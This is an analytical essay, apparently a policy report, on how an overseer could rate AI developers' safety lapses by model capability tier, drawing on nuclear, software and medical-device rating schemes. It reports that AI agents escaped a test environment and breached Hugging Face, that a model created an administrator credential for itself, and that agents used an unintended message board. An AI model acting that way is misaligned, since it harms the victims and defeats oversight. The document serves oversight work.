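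In June, a jailbreak that released Mythos's ability to write exploits would have scored very high for capability gain. Once a free model can do nearly the same, the score falls towards zero, even though more people than ever can launch such attacks. It may not reach zero, because running GLM-5.3 without its safeguards takes enormous computing power, which many criminals don't have.

The effect can also build up across developers. Suppose that ten companies in turn each release, through a lapse, an ability 20 percent more dangerous than what was already available. Each increase is modest, but together they multiply the danger by 1.2<sup>10</sup>, or about six. Assessors who compared each lapse only with the current baseline would rate none of them as serious.

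The current baseline is still the right comparison for deciding how strongly to respond to one developer, because a harsh response can't take back what other companies have already released. To track the overall trend, an overseer could also score each lapse against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of 2026. The gap between the two scores would grow as free models improved, and would show how much of any apparent drop in severity came from the moving baseline.

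Some developers define their tiers relative to the moving baseline. Amazon's cyberattack threshold, in the collection by Jackson and colleagues, counts only help that goes beyond "other publicly available research or tools". An unchanged model could therefore drop out of Amazon's top tier because free models had caught up. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do regardless of what else is available, so its models would stay in their tiers.

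### Which lapses to rate by tier

The model's capability tier is a good guide for rating a finding when the lapse releases all or most of what the model can do, but a poor one when it releases a single behaviour.

| Lapse | What it releases | Use the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Every ability, without the developer's safeguards | Yes, in every domain |
| Agents able to leave a sandbox | Everything the agents can do with their tools | Yes, along with evidence of propensity |
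| Universal jailbreak, or all classifiers off | Most abilities in the affected domains | Yes, in those domains |
| New jailbreak that nobody has tested | Unknown | Yes, provisionally |
| Narrow jailbreak that a tester has reproduced | One behaviour or a few | No, use capability gain |
| Bypass into the safety margin | Help that other models already give | No |

The moving baseline applies only to misuse. A criminal who can't use one model may switch to another, so the risk the first model adds depends on how much better it is than the second. An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks a company does harm that would not otherwise have happened, whatever tools criminals have. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have done the same damage if a free model of equal skill had been available.

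A tier that was right when the developer assigned it will start to overstate the capability gain from misuse lapses as free models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that free models trail the best models by about four months. If an overseer reviewed tiers once a year, a model at the frontier in January might have a free equivalent by May, and inspectors would keep rating misuse lapses too high until the following January. The four-month estimate is for models in general, but one free model is enough to move the baseline, as GLM-5.3 nearly did while its rivals scored zero. It would make more sense to review the tier whenever a new open-weight model comes close to the threshold in a domain. The review should change only the weight that inspectors give to misuse lapses, because the model is as capable as before and its agents need the same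 containment.

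## How other fields let the hazard set the rating

An inspector who knows the model's tier still needs a rule for combining the tier with the seriousness of the lapse. An hour without a monitor on a top-tier model, for example, may matter less than a year without one on a low-tier model. Regulators and security teams in other fields have dealt with this problem for decades. Some cap the rating according to the hazard, some publish graded lists of examples, and some multiply part of the score by the importance of the system at risk.

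### A ceiling set by the worst outcome

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from Level 1, an anomaly, to Level 7, a major accident such as Chernobyl. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990 to tell the public how serious events are. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Most events involve failed equipment or procedures and harm nobody, so a scale based only on actual harm would rate them all zero. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) therefore allows ratings up to Level 3 for failed safety provisions alone. The limit is lower for material that could do little damage even if every safety provision failed.

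For a radioactive source, the limit depends on the source's category. Raters find the category by dividing the source's activity by the isotope's *D value*, the activity above which a source could cause severe injury if it isn't managed safely.

| | Category 4 | Category 3 | Category 2 | Category 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity divided by D value | 0.01 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 10 to 1,000 | 1,000 or more |
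| Worst consequences if every safety provision fails | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Highest rating for failed safety provisions alone | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 |

Iridium-192, for example, has a D value of 0.08 terabecquerels. In one of the IAEA's worked examples, thieves steal an industrial radiography device containing 4 terabecquerels of it. That is 50 times the D value, so the source is in Category 2 and the theft starts at Level 2, the highest rating available. Searchers find the device intact a day later, and the final rating drops to Level 1. An overseer couldn't lower the rating for stolen model weights in this way, because a thief who gave back one copy might have kept another.

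The ceiling depends only on the source, and the rating beneath it depends on which safety provisions still worked. The IAEA has separate entries for a failure to monitor radiation, so the method is easy to try on an AI monitor. Suppose an overseer treated a low-tier model like a Category 4 source and a top-tier model like a Category 1 source. The ten-day outage would then get these ratings:

| Model | Monitor off, other safeguards working | Monitor off, no other safeguard working |
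|---|---|---|
| Low tier | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Top tier | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |

When raters have a choice of levels, they pick the higher one if only one layer of protection remained, or if the event points to a weak *safety culture*, meaning the organisation doesn't give safety the attention it needs. Signs of this include a series of human errors, or a repeat of an earlier event that the operator failed to learn from. Under this rule, a developer that had lost a monitor in an earlier server migration would get the higher rating.

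A ceiling suits the inability argument, which supports little beyond a maximum rating for weak models. On the low-tier model, the outage can't rate above Level 1, however long it lasted and whatever else had failed. On the top-tier model, the ceiling lets the rating depend on evidence about the other safeguards, so an overseer doesn't have to rate a well-protected strong model above a poorly protected weaker one.

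But a ceiling is only as reliable as the category that sets it. Anyone with the right instrument can measure a radioactive source's activity, and physics limits the damage it can do, but a developer's tests may miss a model's ability altogether. If the developer mistakenly puts a dangerous model in the low tier, the ceiling will limit every later rating. The IAEA partly guards against this by having raters assess actual harm separately and use the highest result, so the ceiling would not limit the rating of a lapse that hurt people. An AI overseer should copy that rule.

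Ceilings also compress differences in hazard. The worst consequences for Category 1 are three levels, or about a thousandfold, above those for Category 4, but the ceilings are only two levels apart. Categories 2 and 3 share a ceiling even though their worst consequences differ by a level. That may be fine for informing the public, which is all the IAEA wants INES to do. The IAEA advises against using the scale to compare the safety of different facilities, and the scale excludes malicious acts. An overseer deciding how to respond to a misuse lapse would need finer distinctions.

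### Examples graded by quantity

The NRC's Enforcement Policy lists typical violations at four severity levels, from I, the most serious, to IV. The NRC (2026) put a revised version into effect on 27 February. Its commissioners had approved the changes the previous November, according to Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025). Wright's *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy* contains the chairman's vote for a draft of the full text, but some details, such as the dollar amounts, may have changed before publication.

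The draft's examples for the security of radioactive material use Category 1 and Category 2 quantities, which correspond to the IAEA's categories.

| Violation | Category 1 quantity | Category 2 quantity |
|---|---|---|
| A security failure leads to theft, diversion or sabotage | I | II |
| The operator fails to respond at once to an attempted theft, but the thief gets nothing | III | III |
| The operator has no programme to detect unauthorised access, or the programme breaks down | III | III |
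| An isolated gap in detection that would be hard to exploit | IV | IV |

The quantity changes the level only after someone has taken or sabotaged the material. Before then, the level depends on whether the programme failed or the gap was isolated. For much smaller amounts, the quantity and the programme both matter. Leaving material unsecured is a Level III violation if there is more than 1,000 times the amount that requires a warning label. Between 10 and 1,000 times that amount, it is Level IV if the failure was isolated, the operator had a working programme to catch such failures, and the material had a label or the area had a sign. Without a working programme, it is Level III.

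Under rules like these, the ten-day outage on a top-tier model would be Level III or IV. It would be Level III if the developer had no way to notice that a monitor had stopped, because its programme would have failed. Level IV would be more appropriate if the developer had an alarm that failed once and the gap would have been hard to exploit. The same outage on a low-tier model would be Level IV or too minor to cite, unless the developer had no working programme. If a thief had used the outage to steal the top-tier model's weights, the rating would rise to Level I.

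Lists are easy to apply because an inspector compares one case with another without estimating anything. A new overseer can also start with a provisional list. The NRC wrote its first severity examples for these quantities as interim guidance in September 2006 and moved them into the policy in July 2011, according to the Federal Register (2025). More recently, the NRC withdrew its interim guidance on portable gauges because the policy now includes an example that covers them. An AI overseer could likewise publish a dozen provisional examples and replace them as real findings come in.

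The drawback is that a list covers only what its writers thought of. The NRC tells its staff that the examples are neither exhaustive nor controlling, so someone still has to judge the cases in between. Lists also need updating when the rules they refer to change. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposes changing the protection rules for these quantities, weeks after the new policy took effect. AI developers rewrite their safety policies more often than the NRC changes its rules, so an example that named one company's tier could be out of date within months.

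Hazard also affects the fine. Wright's draft sets a base penalty for each type of licensee: $350,000 for a power reactor, $35,000 for an industrial radiographer, and $17,500 for a small medical user. The fine is the full base penalty for a Level I violation, 80 percent of it for Level II, and half for Level III. A moderate (Level III) violation at a power reactor costs $175,000, ten times as much as the most serious (Level I) violation by a small medical user. The NRC sets higher penalties where there is more nuclear material and a release would be worse, but it also considers what each type of licensee can afford.

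A scale like that, applied to AI oversight, would charge a large developer more for an outage on its weakest model than a small developer for an outage on a dangerous one. This may be reasonable for a fine, which has to be large enough for a rich company to notice, but not for the rating. The NRC separates the two by choosing the severity level first and then applying the licensee's base amount.

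### A multiplier for the affected system

Security teams rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident responders. The base score describes the flaw in general, and an organisation can then adjust it for its own systems. For example, a flaw that leaks data matters more on a server that holds medical records than on one that holds only public documents.

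In version 3.1, the adjustment is a weight of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 on the flaw's impact. Take a flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet without a password, and that exposes all the confidential data on a system but doesn't let the attacker change or disable anything. Its adjusted score is

3.89 + 6.42 × (weight × 0.56),

rounded up to one decimal place. The 3.89 reflects how easy the flaw is to exploit, and 0.56 is the value for a complete loss of confidentiality.

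| Importance of keeping the data secret | Weight | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 5.7 | Medium |
| Medium | 1 | 7.5 | High |
| High | 1.5 | 9.3 | Critical |

If an overseer scored the monitor outage like this flaw and used the tier as the weight, the outage would get 5.7 on a low-tier model and 9.3 on a top-tier one. The top-tier model rightly scores higher, but 5.7 is too high for a model that can't do serious harm. The formula adds ease of exploitation to impact instead of multiplying the two, so a flaw that is easy to exploit scores fairly high even when its impact is tiny.

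Near the top of the CVSS scale, scores can also stop rising with the importance of the system. A flaw that is equally easy to exploit but gives an attacker complete control scores 9.8 on systems of both medium and high importance, because the formula caps the impact. An overseer who copied the cap would give a grave lapse the same rating on a very dangerous model as on a somewhat less dangerous one.

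CVSS version 4.0 now assumes that a system's importance is high if nobody has stated it. A similar default is worth adopting for AI. It would treat a model without a tier as top-tier until someone had assessed it, giving developers a reason to test their internal models early.

A multiplier works properly only when the overseer applies it to an estimate of risk. It distorts ratings on a scale like INES, where each level stands for a tenfold increase. Doubling a score of 1 to 2 raises the rated risk tenfold, but doubling a score of 3 to 6 raises it a thousandfold, so the same difference in tier would count for a hundred times more on the more serious lapse. On such a scale, the tier has to add a fixed number of levels.

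With the worked example's invented numbers, the right multipliers would be 1 for the low tier, 100 for the middle and 1,000 for the top. The multiplier is the most precise of the three rules, but it also depends most on the real size of the steps between tiers, which nobody knows.

### Why device recalls have a class of their own

All of these rules use a hazard class chosen in advance as some guide to how serious a later fault will be. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not do this for medical devices. Before a device goes on sale, the FDA puts it in one of three classes, with Class III for those that need the strictest controls. If the device later proves faulty, the FDA gives the recall a separate class based on how dangerous that fault is. Recall classes are numbered in the opposite direction, so Class I is the most serious and covers faults with a reasonable probability of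 causing serious injury or death.

*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examines how the devices involved in the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA judged most serious had reached the market. The more demanding route is premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. The easier route, 510(k) clearance, requires the manufacturer to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Of the 113 recalls, 80 (71 percent) involved devices cleared by the easier route, 21 (19 percent) involved devices with premarket approval, and eight involved devices exempt from review.

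So if the FDA had used the route to market as a ceiling on the recall class, it would have underrated most of its most serious recalls. For example, the FDA puts most infusion pumps in the middle device class because it considers the available controls sufficient to make them reasonably safe, but a faulty pump can still kill a patient with an overdose. The device class reflects how much control a device needs rather than the worst harm it can do. Developers' capability thresholds have the same weakness because they are also triggers for safeguards.

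The FDA clears thousands of devices a year by the easier route and approves only a few dozen by the demanding one, so the 71 percent doesn't show that cleared devices are at least as dangerous as approved ones. If there were fifty clearances for every approval, the 80 recalls would be spread over fifty times as many devices, and an approved device would be about 13 times as likely as a cleared one to have a grave recall. The hazard class might then predict the average device's risk well, even though a single fault can be more severe than the class suggests.

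The route is also an imperfect measure of the class. Automated external defibrillators were in Class III during those years, yet they reached the market through 510(k) clearance, and the FDA didn't require premarket approval for them until 2015. Zuckerman and colleagues counted recalls by route, so their figures can't establish how well the classes predict recalls.

For AI, this suggests capping the rating only where tests show by a clear margin that a model can't do serious harm. A developer's decision that a model needs few safeguards isn't enough. For other models, the tier is a reasonable starting point, and evidence about the particular lapse should be able to move the rating up or down.

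### A lapse-by-tier matrix

An overseer could combine the tier and the lapse in a small table, known as a *risk matrix*. The columns are the three tiers, and the rows are a measure of the lapse that includes both its length and its effect on the safeguards. One simple measure is *equivalent days*, which is the length of the lapse in days multiplied by *r*, the rise in an attempt's chance of getting past the safeguards. The ten-day outage with an *r* of 0.58 comes to 5.8 equivalent days. On the top-tier model with further safeguards, where *r* was 0.009, it comes to 0.09.

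| Equivalent days | Low tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Minor | Minor | Moderate |
| 1 to 10 | Minor | Moderate | Serious |
| Over 10 | Minor | Serious | Serious |

The low-tier column sets a maximum rating, as in INES. The ten-day outage is rated minor on the low-tier model, moderate on the middle one and serious on the top one. With the further safeguards, the rating for the top model drops to moderate.

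Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that tables like this can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and this matrix does. The figures below use the worked example's 100 attempts a year and its invented chances of severe harm.

| Lapse | Equivalent days | Added risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low tier, monitor off for a year | 212 | 5.8 in 100,000 | Minor |
| Middle tier, monitor off for a day and a half | 0.87 | 2.4 in 100,000 | Minor |
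| Top tier with further safeguards, monitor off for two days | 0.018 | 4.9 in 1,000,000 | Moderate |

The top-tier lapse gets the highest rating but has the smallest risk, about a fifth that of the middle-tier lapse and a twelfth that of the low-tier one. An overseer that followed the matrix would send its inspectors to the developer with the least risky lapse.

Cox found that the problem is worst when the two quantities in a matrix tend to move in opposite directions, and called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. In a two-by-two matrix with probability and severity both on a scale from 0 to 1 and a dividing line at 0.5, a risk is low if both values are under the line, medium if one is over it, and high if both are. If the two values always add up to 0.75, a risk with values of 0.4 and 0.35 has a product of 0.14 and is rated low, while a risk with values of 0.1 and 0.65 has a product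 of only 0.065 and is rated medium. Every medium risk in this set is smaller than every low one, so a manager would do better to pick at random than to use the matrix.

Frontier AI may be one of them, because *r* will tend to fall as the tier rises if developers keep their promise to protect stronger models better.

The overseer can partly repair the matrix above by adding a row for lapses under 0.1 equivalent days and rating them all minor. The two-day lapse on the top model then becomes minor. No top-tier lapse can then outrank a riskier middle-tier one, because the rows are tenfold bands and the invented step between those tiers is also tenfold. The year-long lapse on the low-tier model is still rated minor, which is too low. The overseer could allow low-tier lapses to be rated moderate beyond 100 equivalent days, where their risk matches that of the other moderate lapses.

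The repair works only if the step between the tiers is tenfold. If a lapse on the top tier were a hundred times worse than on the middle one, a lapse of 0.09 equivalent days on the top model would add a risk of about 2.5 in 10,000 and rate as minor. A lapse of 1.1 equivalent days on the middle model would add 3 in 100,000, an eighth as much, and rate as moderate. Any such table assumes a size for the steps, so an overseer can't avoid the assumption by drawing one up.

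Cox advised using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them. For an AI overseer, that would mean publishing the assumed step between tiers and giving a worked example for each cell, much as the NRC does for its severity levels. If an inspector has a decent estimate of the equivalent days, it is better to multiply them by the assumed step than to use the matrix. The matrix is for the more common case where the inspector can only judge the gap to be small, medium or large.

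The column should also match what the lapse released, so a narrow jailbreak of a top-tier model may belong in the low-tier column.

### When a lapse touches several models

A single monitor may cover a dozen models, but the matrix needs one tier for each domain. The US government has a similar problem with computer systems that hold several kinds of information. Under FIPS 199, a standard published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2004, agencies give each kind of information three ratings of low, moderate or high, based on the damage that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. The system's rating in each of these categories is the highest given to any information on it, a rule known as the *high water mark*.

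One of the standard's examples is a control system at a power plant. It holds sensor readings, which are rated high for integrity and availability and for which confidentiality doesn't matter, and routine administrative records, which are rated low on all three. The system as a whole is therefore rated high for integrity and availability, and low for confidentiality. An overseer should keep capability domains separate in the same way. If a failed monitor covered one model in the top tier for cyberattack and another in the middle tier for biology, the finding would be top-tier for cyberattack and middle-tier for biology.

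FIPS 199 is for choosing protection in advance, when it makes sense to count everything on the system. A finding concerns something that has already gone wrong, so the inspector should first work out which models the lapse could affect. The IAEA does this when several radioactive packages travel together. If a fire threatens all of them, raters use the total contents, but if one package has the wrong label, they use that package alone. The NRC has the same rule for theft. Under a note to Wright's draft, if thieves take only a Category 2 quantity from an operator that holds a Category 1 quantity in total, the stolen quantity determines the severity level. An outage that affected only a developer's weakest model should likewise get that model's tier, even if the developer's best model was running in the same building.

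The highest tier doesn't reflect how many models were exposed. If the monitor failed on ten top-tier models, each with 100 attempts a year, the added risk would be ten times that of one model, but the highest tier would be the same. The IAEA adds up the hazards of radioactive sources. In one of its examples, a stolen construction gauge contained 0.47 gigabecquerels of caesium-137 (D value 100) and 1.6 gigabecquerels of americium-beryllium (D value 60). The total is 0.47/100 + 1.6/60 = 0.031, which makes the gauge a Category 4 source.

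When one monitor fails on several models, an overseer should add up the attempts on all of them, but not their capabilities. Ten models that can't help a novice make a weapon still can't, even together, when the same monitor fails on all of them. Agents that work together may be an exception, as the Hugging Face breach suggested.

Two products can also share one underlying model, and so one tier, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. The differences between them belong in *N* and *r*. If the classifiers failed on the public version, the inspector would count the public's many attempts and whatever safeguards remained. If someone stole the shared weights, the inspector would count one theft. A smaller model trained to imitate the larger one needs its own tier, because it may have lost some of the larger model's abilities. A version with further training starts in its parent's tier, but the developer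 should test it again because it may have gained abilities.

The hardest case is a faulty process that will also apply to a future model. Suppose the monitor was left off after a migration because the company's migration procedure has no step for switching it back on. The only model affected so far is in the middle tier, but a top-tier model will arrive in six months and go through the same procedure.

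The NRC has a precedent for counting future hazards. A reactor under construction has no fuel in it, so a bad weld can't yet cause a radiation accident. But in Wright's draft, a breakdown in quality control is a Level I violation if it leaves several finished structures or systems unable to perform their safety functions. The fault is built into something that will be dangerous later. A lapse during training can pose the same problem, as with the unintended message board that OpenAI's agents used. An overseer should rate such a lapse by the tier it expects the finished model to reach, and revise the rating once the model has been tested.

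The migration procedure is different because the developer can still fix it before the new model arrives. The past outage added a risk of 1.6 in 10,000 on the middle-tier model. The same outage on the top-tier model would add 1.6 in 1,000, so if the unchanged procedure has a 30 percent chance of causing one, the future risk is 0.3 × 1.6 in 1,000, or 4.8 in 10,000. That is three times the risk from the past outage, but adding the missing step removes nearly all of it. The inspector should therefore rate the finding by the middle tier and order the developer to correct the procedure before the top-tier model uses it. If the developer misses that deadline, the failure to fix a known fault is a new finding, which the inspector should rate by the top tier.

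## Jumps in rating at the threshold

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a few vetted customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised security work, and opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to everyone in the programme. CNA reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical for cyberattack and GPT-5.6 Cyber High. Suppose the programme's identity check fails for a day and an outsider gets in. An inspector who rates by tier would rate the failure higher if the outsider reached GPT-6 Cyber than if they reached only GPT-5.6 Cyber. The rating would be the same whether GPT-6 Cyber was far beyond the Critical threshold or barely past it.

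A *cliff effect* is a large change in rating caused by a small difference in capability or test results at a threshold. Part of it comes from using tiers, because the rating would jump at the threshold even if tests were perfect. The rest comes from errors in placing a model, because a small chance error in a test result can put it in the wrong tier.

### The step built into a tier

Suppose the expected harm from a particular lapse rises tenfold between the bottom and the top of each tier. If it is 1 for the weakest model in the lower tier, it is 10 at the threshold and 100 at the top of the upper tier. The overseer needs a single value for all the models in a tier. The square root of the product of the tier's lowest and highest values keeps the largest error, measured as a ratio, as small as possible. This value is √(1 × 10), or about 3.2, for the lower tier and √(10 × 100), or about 32,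 for the upper tier.

| Model | True harm to expect | Value for its tier | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the lower tier | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 times too high |
| Just below the line | 9.9 | 3.2 | 3.1 times too low |
| Just above the line | 10.1 | 32 | 3.1 times too high |
| Top of the upper tier | 100 | 32 | 3.2 times too low |

The two models on either side of the threshold differ by 2 percent, but their ratings differ tenfold. The models at the bottom and top of the lower tier get the same rating, even though they differ tenfold.

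If harm rises by a factor of *w* across a tier, even the best single value for that tier can be wrong by a factor of √*w*, or about 32 when harm rises a thousandfold. OpenAI's Critical tier has no upper limit, so no single value limits the error, and an overseer can only choose a minimum.

Dividing a thousandfold range into three narrower, tenfold tiers would cut the worst error from a factor of 32 to 3.2. In April 2025, however, OpenAI reduced its four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) to the top two. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the lower two had been useful even though they triggered little, because they belonged to a scale from 0.0 to 4.0 on which a reader could place a model between levels. If a whole level stood for a tenfold rise in harm, a tenth of a level would be a rise of about 26 percent, so small differences in capability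 would no longer cause large jumps in rating. But an evaluator would have to defend the difference between a 2.7 and a 2.8, and current tests may not be good enough for that.

### Why the NRC's steps do less damage

Reactor ratings also jump at thresholds. A finding that adds 9.9 in a million to the yearly core damage frequency is White, and one that adds 10.1 in a million is Yellow. But unlike capability tiers, the colour bands divide the total estimated increase in risk. The NRC's analysts first estimate that increase, taking into account how long the fault lasted and which other equipment could have compensated, and then convert it to a colour. The estimate may be wrong, but a finding with a higher estimate never gets a less serious colour than one with a lower estimate.

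An overseer who uses the tier rounds off one input before combining it with the others, which can put two lapses in the wrong order. For example, a monitor might be off for 20 days on the model just below the line in the table and for three days on the model just above it. If expected harm grows in proportion to time, the first lapse scores 20 × 9.9 = 198 and the second 3 × 10.1 ≈ 30. With the tier values, the scores are 20 × 3.2 = 64 and 3 × 32 = 96, so the second lapse gets the higher rating even though the first has more than six times the expected harm.

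These jumps would matter less if the overseer knew where in its tier each model lay. The NRC raised a similar concern about inputs in 2006, when it told its staff not to lean deliberately towards caution because of uncertainties that run in both directions, or to offset an optimistic assumption about one factor with a cautious one about another. A precautionary classification is deliberately cautious, so a risk calculation that uses it no longer gives a best estimate.

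### Placing a model on the wrong side of the line

Suppose a model's test score equals its true ability plus a normally distributed random error. How often the test puts the model in the wrong tier then depends only on how far its true ability is from the threshold, measured in standard deviations of the error.

| Distance from the line, in standard deviations | Chance of the wrong tier |
|---|---|
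| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2% |

A model close to the threshold is often placed in the wrong tier. In the earlier table, the model just below the threshold gets a value about three times too low when the developer places it correctly, and about three times too high when the developer misplaces it. The error is about the same size either way, but the ratings become less repeatable, since two equally careful evaluators could produce ratings that differ tenfold.

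Misplacing a model that is further from the line causes a larger error but happens less often. If one standard deviation of test error corresponds to a doubling of harm, a model two standard deviations below the line has a true value of 2.5. Placing it above the line gives it a value of 32, nearly 13 times too high, but this happens about one time in 44.

Scores on small tests have large errors. If a benchmark has 20 problems and the threshold is 60 percent, a model that can solve half of all problems of that kind has a 25 percent chance of solving at least 12 and reaching the threshold. With 80 problems, the chance is about 5 percent. Averaging four independent tests halves the standard deviation. For a model half a standard deviation from the threshold on one test, this lowers the chance of landing in the wrong tier from 31 to 16 percent.

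Running more tests doesn't remove an error that they all share. One such error is weak *elicitation*, which means testing with too little effort to bring out a model's full ability. Suppose a model lies half a standard deviation above the line, but weak elicitation lowers its scores by a full standard deviation on average. It would land below the line 69 percent of the time. Contamination raises scores instead, because a model may have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI was worried about contamination after GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, so it built a replacement test from 20 flaws that had been disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the replacement.

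OpenAI gave no pass mark for Critical on that benchmark. Its decision also rested on experts' attempts to attack a hardened browser and operating system with the model, and on their reading of words such as "many" and "hardened". The threshold's position is therefore also uncertain. If that uncertainty is as large as the test error and independent of it, the combined standard deviation is √2 times that of the test error alone. A model one standard deviation of test error from the threshold then has a 24 percent chance of being put in the wrong tier, instead of 16 percent.

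### One lapse on GPT-6 Astra at three dates

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how the same lapse could get different ratings within a few weeks. On 7 August 2026, after several days of new test results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cyberattack. It also said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it named Astra its first Critical model.

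Suppose a monitor on Astra had been off for ten days in July, August or September. For simplicity, a lapse on a High model counts as 1 and the same lapse on a Critical model as 10. The probabilities in the last column are invented to represent what an overseer might reasonably have believed at the time.

| Monitor off | OpenAI's position at the time | Rating by confirmed tier | Rating by precautionary tier | Rating weighted by probability |
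|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 July | No level announced for Astra; Sol at High | 1 | 1 | 1.5 (5% chance of Critical) |
| 12–21 August | Could not rule out Critical | 1 | 10 | 4.6 (40%) |
| 5–14 September | Critical | 10 | 10 | 9.6 (95%) |

The July row assumes that the inspector treats a new model as being in the same tier as the last one the developer assessed. If every unassessed model counted as top-tier by default, the July outage would have been rated 10 from the start. A good argument for that default is that developers' newest models are the most likely to have crossed a capability threshold without anyone having checked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports one such sign, in which another internal model from Astra's family had used material left behind by earlier agents to create an administrator credential for itself.

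An overseer should rate a lapse by what the model could do at the time of the lapse, using the best evidence available at the time of the rating. If the July version of Astra was about as capable as the September one, the July outage was about as serious as the same outage would have been in September, and the inspector should raise its rating once the September result is known. A separate question is whether the developer should have known how capable the model was. That affects whether there was a lapse at all and how much blame it deserves.

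The July version may have been weaker, however, because Astra was still in development. OpenAI paused certain training runs, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, so the model probably changed less than it otherwise would have. Someone would have to test a copy saved in July to find out. An overseer could require developers to keep such copies while a finding is open.

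The threshold also changed what counted as a lapse. OpenAI's new monitoring rule for models at Sol's level or above at first covered only training and evaluations. On 7 August, OpenAI added a requirement to monitor every use of Astra with tools. If an engineer ran Astra on an ordinary office task without a monitor on 6 August, this requirement did not apply, but doing the same on 8 August would have been a lapse on a model that might be Critical. An inspector could therefore go from no finding to one with the highest rating. To avoid this, the inspector can ask whether monitoring was already sound practice before the company wrote the rule.

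### Were the Hugging Face models already Critical?

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Two weeks before the Astra announcement, several AI policy experts argued that the models responsible were already Critical, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*. Under OpenAI's framework, once a model reaches Critical, the company will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

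Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models met the Critical threshold on a plain reading, because they had worked independently over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face and combined several previously unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, reached a similar view about the unreleased internal model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

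Johnston also pointed out that one of the two routes to Critical requires exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels", but the flaws in the Hugging Face attack may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. The later evaluation of Astra included an attack that went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system, so OpenAI's evidence for Astra was stronger on this point.

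The experts have a better case under the other route, in which a model is given a general goal and devises a new kind of attack on a hardened target. OpenAI had asked the agents to solve test problems, and they devised the attack on Hugging Face themselves. Whether Hugging Face was hardened and whether the strategy was new are still debatable. The agents also helped one another, which OpenAI says amplified their abilities, so the breach is weaker evidence of what a single copy of the model can do. But OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how many copies may take part, and if a developer routinely runs hundreds at once, a containment lapse releases their combined ability.

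OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models met the threshold, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* got no response either. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it would review the matter under the framework with its safety committee and advisory group after completing its investigation. Its statement of 7 August put Sol at High. On 1 September it described Astra as the first model it was designating Critical, which implies that it had not rated the internal model Critical. It did not publicly explain how the internal model fell short.

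A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its framework required at the High tier. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were needed only if the model could also work alone for long periods. According to Fortune (2026), the group answered that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. An overseer that relies on developers' tiers will have to settle such disputes, or at least decide which reading to use until someone else settles them.

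### When the finding is evidence about the tier

An inspector's rating of the containment lapse that let the agents out depends on the model's tier, but the breach is also some of the best evidence about that tier. OpenAI treated it as evidence of capability, writing that the incident implied the "theoretical capabilities" seen in tests also applied in real-world settings.

An invented example shows how much this can change the rating. Before the lapse, the inspector thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model is Critical. A Critical model would turn such a lapse into a breach 30 percent of the time, and a High model 5 percent of the time. After a breach, the chance that the model is Critical is

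(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.6.

With High counting as 1 and Critical as 10, the rating rises from 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. If the same lapse on the same model had caused no breach, the chance that the model is Critical would have fallen to about 16 percent and the rating to 2.4. The developer's conduct was identical in both cases, and rating findings separately from incidents was meant to keep luck out of the rating.

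The inspector can reasonably learn from the breach, since it does make it more likely that the model is dangerous. The circularity becomes a problem when the same fact is counted twice. An overseer might raise the rating because real harm occurred, then raise it again because the harm suggested a higher tier. Someone might even cite the resulting rating as proof that the model was Critical, although the rating was based on that assumption.

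To avoid this, the inspector can rate the lapse using the tier supported by earlier evidence and record the actual harm separately. The final rating can be the higher of the two, as in the IAEA's scale for nuclear events. New tests can then determine the model's tier without relying on the breach. The inspector can still use the breach as evidence when rating a different lapse on the same model, such as a weakness in the protection of its weights, because it counts only once there.

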